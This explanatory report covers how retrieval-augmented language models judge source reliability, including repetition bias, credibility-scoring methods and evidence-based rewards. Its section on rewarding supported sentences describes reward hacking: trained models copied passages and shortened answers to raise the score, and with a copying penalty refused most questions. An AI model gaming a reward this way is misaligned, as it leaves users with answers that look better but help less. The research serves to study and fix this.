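All 13 models preferred a fact with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and government generally ranked above newspapers. These preferences are clearer than the near-zero source discernment in Learn2Discern, perhaps because telling a government agency from a social media user is easier than telling a reliable news site from an unreliable one.

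The researchers then gave the social media side extra support against a single table from a government agency:

| Support for the social media side | Average shift in preference (points) | Side the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

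The models responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people behind it. This matters for RAG because a search can return the same press release from three websites, or overlapping chunks of one document.

Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. In a separate test without repetition, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". This was the correct option because nothing in the tables showed which fact was right, but nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%.

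### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried a remedy on one small model, Gemma-3-4B. It uses two copies of the model, a "teacher" that stays fixed and a "student" that training changes:

1. The researchers took 1,500 conflicting pairs with newspapers and private individuals as sources.
2. They made two versions of each prompt, one with each table shown once and one with a table repeated.
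3. The teacher read only the version without repetition. Its probabilities for the two answers became the target.
4. The student read both versions, and training moved its probabilities towards the target each time.
5. A further 200 training steps used only the prompts without repetition, to preserve the original preferences.

In step 4, training minimises this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition)

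*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. The larger weight, 0.8, trains the student mainly to give the same answer when a table is repeated.

The researchers tested the student on entities that had not appeared in its training, and on government and social media sources, which were also absent from it. They also added an instruction to consider credibility, so the results show the combined effect of the training and the instruction.

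| Conflict | Shift caused by repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

Repetition bias fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for government sources over no source, and its preference for government sources over social media grew. These results are averages over seven training runs. The model's success on unseen types of source suggests that it learned more than a list of names.

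But the student was trained to reproduce the teacher's own preference consistently, whether or not that preference was right. If the original model gave too much weight to a famous newspaper, the student would learn to do the same. The test also used only tables and a forced choice between two answers, with no reasoning, so a hospital could not assume that the method would work on long passages that partly agree.

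A simpler solution would be to delete duplicates before the model reads them. This would have worked in the experiment, but Schuster and colleagues point out that it would be harder in a real RAG tool. They add that a tool should not delete duplicates without regard to their sources. Two courts that reach the same conclusion independently give a lawyer more support than one court quoted twice, and a model trained to ignore all repetition could treat both cases the same.

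### Two earlier ways to teach reliability

In 2024, *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, by Pan, Cao and colleagues, introduced credibility-aware generation, in which a model learns from examples to give more weight to documents with higher credibility labels. Somebody has to supply the labels so that the model doesn't have to judge the sources itself.

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a credibility-aware model on questions that require facts from several documents, with one false document added to each set. Even with perfect labels, only 5.8% of the model's answers to one set of questions matched the expected wording. The paper's own method scored 45.4% with the same underlying model, Llama-2-7B. The gap is hard to interpret because the credibility-aware model tended to add long explanations, and a correct answer with extra words doesn't count as an exact match.

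Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied a different effect, implicit meta-learning, also in 2024. They trained models on definitions marked with one of two meaningless tags. Only the definitions with the first tag agreed with the rest of the training material. When the models later trained on new definitions, they absorbed more from those with the reliable tag, although nobody had told them what the tags meant.

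This effect concerns what a model learns during training, not how it treats retrieved documents. It suggests that a developer could tag reliable sources in the training data so that the model learns more from them. However, someone who discovered the tag could attach it to false material.

### Where reliability scores come from

Training a model to follow scores is useful only if the scores are good. Three recent methods obtain them differently. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) gives each type of source a fixed weight. Jiang and colleagues ask a language model whether individual facts are true. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely the retrieved documents agree with one another.

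**Fixed weights.** The reranking method multiplies a document's similarity to the question by the weight of its source type:

score = similarity × source weight

Peer-reviewed research has a weight of 0.95, government sources 0.90, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. Each source's score is its weight multiplied by its similarity, so a blog with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.40 and ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.60, which scores 0.54. The researchers chose the weights by judgement.

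They tested the method with ten health questions on a collection of 120 documents, including ten they wrote to be misleading. The share of top-five documents that were relevant to the question, whether or not they were accurate, rose from 48% to 72%. Misleading documents filled 16 of the 50 top-five places before reranking and 14 afterwards. By the paper's figures for each question, exposure to them fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. At least one misleading document remained in the top five for every question.

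The method was less able to suppress misleading documents when the researchers labelled them as a more reliable type. Even an accurate label can mislead, because a retracted trial is still a journal article and would receive a weight of 0.95. A legal tool that weighted sources this way would rank an overruled supreme court decision above a trial court decision that is still good law. Tools that weight documents by type therefore need to check each document's status separately.

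**A model's own knowledge.** ReliableRAG splits each document into short factual claims, and a language model scores each claim from 0 to 10. The claim that Albert Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics receives 0, because Wilhelm Röntgen was. The system then combines this credibility score, on a common scale, with the claim's relevance to the question:

reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

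It links the best claims into chains that lead to an answer, and gives the answering model either the claims themselves or the documents they came from. The researchers tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three public sets. They compared perfect scores, which revealed the false document, with scores that a language model had estimated. These are the percentages of exact matches for Llama3-8B on one set, HotpotQA, with one false document per question:

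| Method | Perfect scores | Estimated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shown in the prompt | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Low-scoring documents removed | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| ReliableRAG, giving claims | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| ReliableRAG, giving documents | 55.1 | 32.3 |

Ordinary RAG scored 19.3% with the false document and 49.9% without it, so even imperfect reliability scores recovered much of the loss. But estimation errors lowered every method's results by about 10 points or more, and ReliableRAG's by 23 points when it gave the model whole documents. In that setup, a false document can reach the model in full if just one of its claims gets a high reliability score.

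With estimated scores, the version that gives claims beat simply removing unreliable documents by only 1.7 points on HotpotQA, and by 4.2 and 6.5 points on the other two datasets. A developer might get most of the benefit by improving the scores and removing unreliable documents. The scorer was also better at judging whole documents than individual claims (AUROC of 0.86 against 0.67).

A more basic problem for professionals is that the method uses a model's existing knowledge to judge retrieved claims, although retrieval is meant to supply what that knowledge lacks. A scorer trained before 2022 might give a low score to the correct claim that the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey*.

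**Agreement between documents.** CrEst needs neither source labels nor a model's opinion. It turns each document into a vector and assumes that a credible document lies close to an unseen "true" one. From the distances between any three documents, it estimates how far each is from the truth:

distance of *i* from the truth = ½ × (*d*ᵢⱼ + *d*ᵢₖ − *d*ⱼₖ)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the average squared distance between documents *i* and *j*. The credibility score is 1 divided by the resulting estimate. In an invented example, *d* is 2 between documents A and B, and 6 between each of them and C. The estimate for A is ½ × (2 + 6 − 6) = 1, which gives a score of 1. The estimate for C is ½ × (6 + 6 − 2) = 5, which gives a score of 0.2.

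CrEst can add the scores to the prompt as labels such as "high credibility", or use them to adjust the model's attention to each document. With labels, Mistral 7B improved by 2 to 7 percentage points on four sets of short questions. Gemma 7B's results varied far more, with a gain of 21.5 points on one set and a loss of 4 on another.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the retrieved documents are unreliable, CrEst may score those documents highest. They consider this rare, citing an analysis of search results from 2016, but it is much more common when professional knowledge changes. Soon after *Casey* was overruled, nearly every older abortion opinion in a legal database would still have described the *Casey* standard, and the new decision would have looked like the outlier. A new guideline that reverses long-standing advice would face the same problem.

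Copied documents also distort the scores. If A and B in the example were identical, the estimated distance of A from the truth would fall to 0 and its score would become infinite. Agreement is good evidence only when the documents are independent, and the method cannot check this, so it could reproduce the repetition bias that Schuster and colleagues tried to remove.

### Rewarding support taught models to copy

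Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One obvious reward is the share of sentences that the retrieved passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that models can increase this reward without becoming more reliable.

A sentence copied from a passage almost always has support, while a sentence in the model's own words may not. The reward is therefore:

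reward = *s*ₐ + ρ × (*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ)

Here *s*ₐ is the share of the model's own sentences that have support, *s*꜀ is the share of copied sentences that have support, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied. Suppose 90% of a model's own sentences and 98% of its copied ones have support. If it copies 40% of its sentences, the reward is 93.2%. If it copies 80%, the reward rises to 96.4%, even though its own sentences are no better supported.

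The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers:

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a limit on how far the model could change | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
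| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would have counted all three as improvements. With the plain reward, the model wrote short, mostly copied answers that omitted much of what the user needed. When the researchers penalised copying, the model refused most questions or wrote empty sentences such as "The song was released."

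Authored-Sentence Credit is a training method that rewards a sentence only if it passes three tests. Fewer than half of its words may come from copied runs of five or more words. The question alone must not be enough to support it, which excludes empty statements. The passages must support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer.

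Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38% after training, and the number of supported sentences rose by a median of 46%. The gains also appeared on three sets not used in training. In a separate check of one model's answers, human reviewers found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

The method rewards supported sentences but not justified refusals, so the trained models refused less often, even when the passages did not contain the answer. This is worrying for professional use. The reward also discourages exact quotations, which a lawyer may want from a statute. Like the plain reward, it gives support from a marketing blog the same credit as support from a clinical guideline, so it cannot teach a model to weigh sources.

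### A reward for stronger medical evidence

Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added source quality to the reward in *Med-R3*. They trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 10,500 medical questions, first to reason about medical problems, then to search for better evidence, and finally to combine the two.

The evidence reward applies in the second stage. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, places each retrieved document on one of six levels:

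1. systematic reviews and meta-analyses
2. randomised trials
3. cohort studies
4. case-control studies
5. case reports and case series
6. expert opinion

The reward, before the researchers rescale it, is:

evidence reward = average of (7 − level) over the retrieved documents

A search that returns one systematic review and one expert opinion scores (6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.5, while one that returns only the review scores 6. The second stage also rewards correct answers and the use of retrieved facts in the reasoning, which should discourage the model from retrieving high-scoring but irrelevant reviews.

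Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over nine tests was 56.0% with the evidence reward and 54.2% without it, so the reward seems to help modestly. On tests unlike the training questions, accuracy was 47.6% with the reward and 45.2% without it.

These figures measure correct answers, not whether the model retrieved stronger evidence or followed the stronger document when two disagreed. The reward mainly affects how the model searches, so a model could learn to find systematic reviews without learning what to do when a review conflicts with a blog.

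The six levels are also cruder than GRADE. They rank evidence by type of study, so a badly run trial ranks above a careful cohort study. They have no separate place for clinical guidelines or Wikipedia articles, although the search collection contained both. For a rare disease, case reports may be the best evidence available, but retrieving them lowers the reward. Identifying a study's type from its text is easier for a language model, though, than grading a bare claim, which models did badly in the study of evidence grades.

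### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published general aims for how their models should treat sources. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to use judgement about documents, search results and the output of other software, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. It also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where that means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support.

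Both companies also want their models to treat instructions inside a retrieved document as information, not commands. This protects users against hidden instructions, but weighing evidence is a different skill, because a model can ignore a command planted in a web page and still repeat a false dose from the same page.

These aims do not specify how a model should rank a statute against a commentary, or a new trial against an older guideline. They are also a poor guide to how a particular product behaves. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a source's track record determined GPT-6 Sol's choices but barely affected GPT-5.4's, although OpenAI made both models.

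### Training on professional standards

A model for lawyers or doctors would need to learn the profession's standards for judging sources and apply them to sources it had not seen in training. Med-R3 comes closest to teaching such standards, because its reward uses a recognised hierarchy of medical evidence. But Lu and colleagues tested it on new questions, not on new kinds of source or another grading system. Schuster and colleagues tested their model on unseen types of source, but they taught it to keep its existing preferences, not to follow a professional standard. Neither experiment used overruled cases or GRADE ratings.

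Researchers could combine these methods. For law, they could give a model two passages that state different rules, each with its court, date and citator record. Lawyers who had read the later decisions would have to supply the right answer, because Schuster and colleagues' teacher, an untrained model, may choose the wrong passage.

In an example based on the car-search cases, the model would see a passage from *Arturo D.* that allows police to search for a driver's identification, with a note that *Lopez* overruled it on this point. The model should follow *Lopez*. In a second version, the note would say that a later court criticised *Arturo D.* on an unrelated point, and the model should not reject the passage for that reason. Without the second version, training could reward a model for avoiding every case with a warning, much as the reward for support taught models to copy.

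The test should then use courts, areas of law and wording that were absent from training, because a model can learn the habits of one labelling system instead of the quality behind it, as the classifier in the evidence-grade study probably did. Researchers should also include some false and missing citator records to measure the harm they cause. Some questions should have only weak retrieved sources, and the model should report this instead of picking the best of them.
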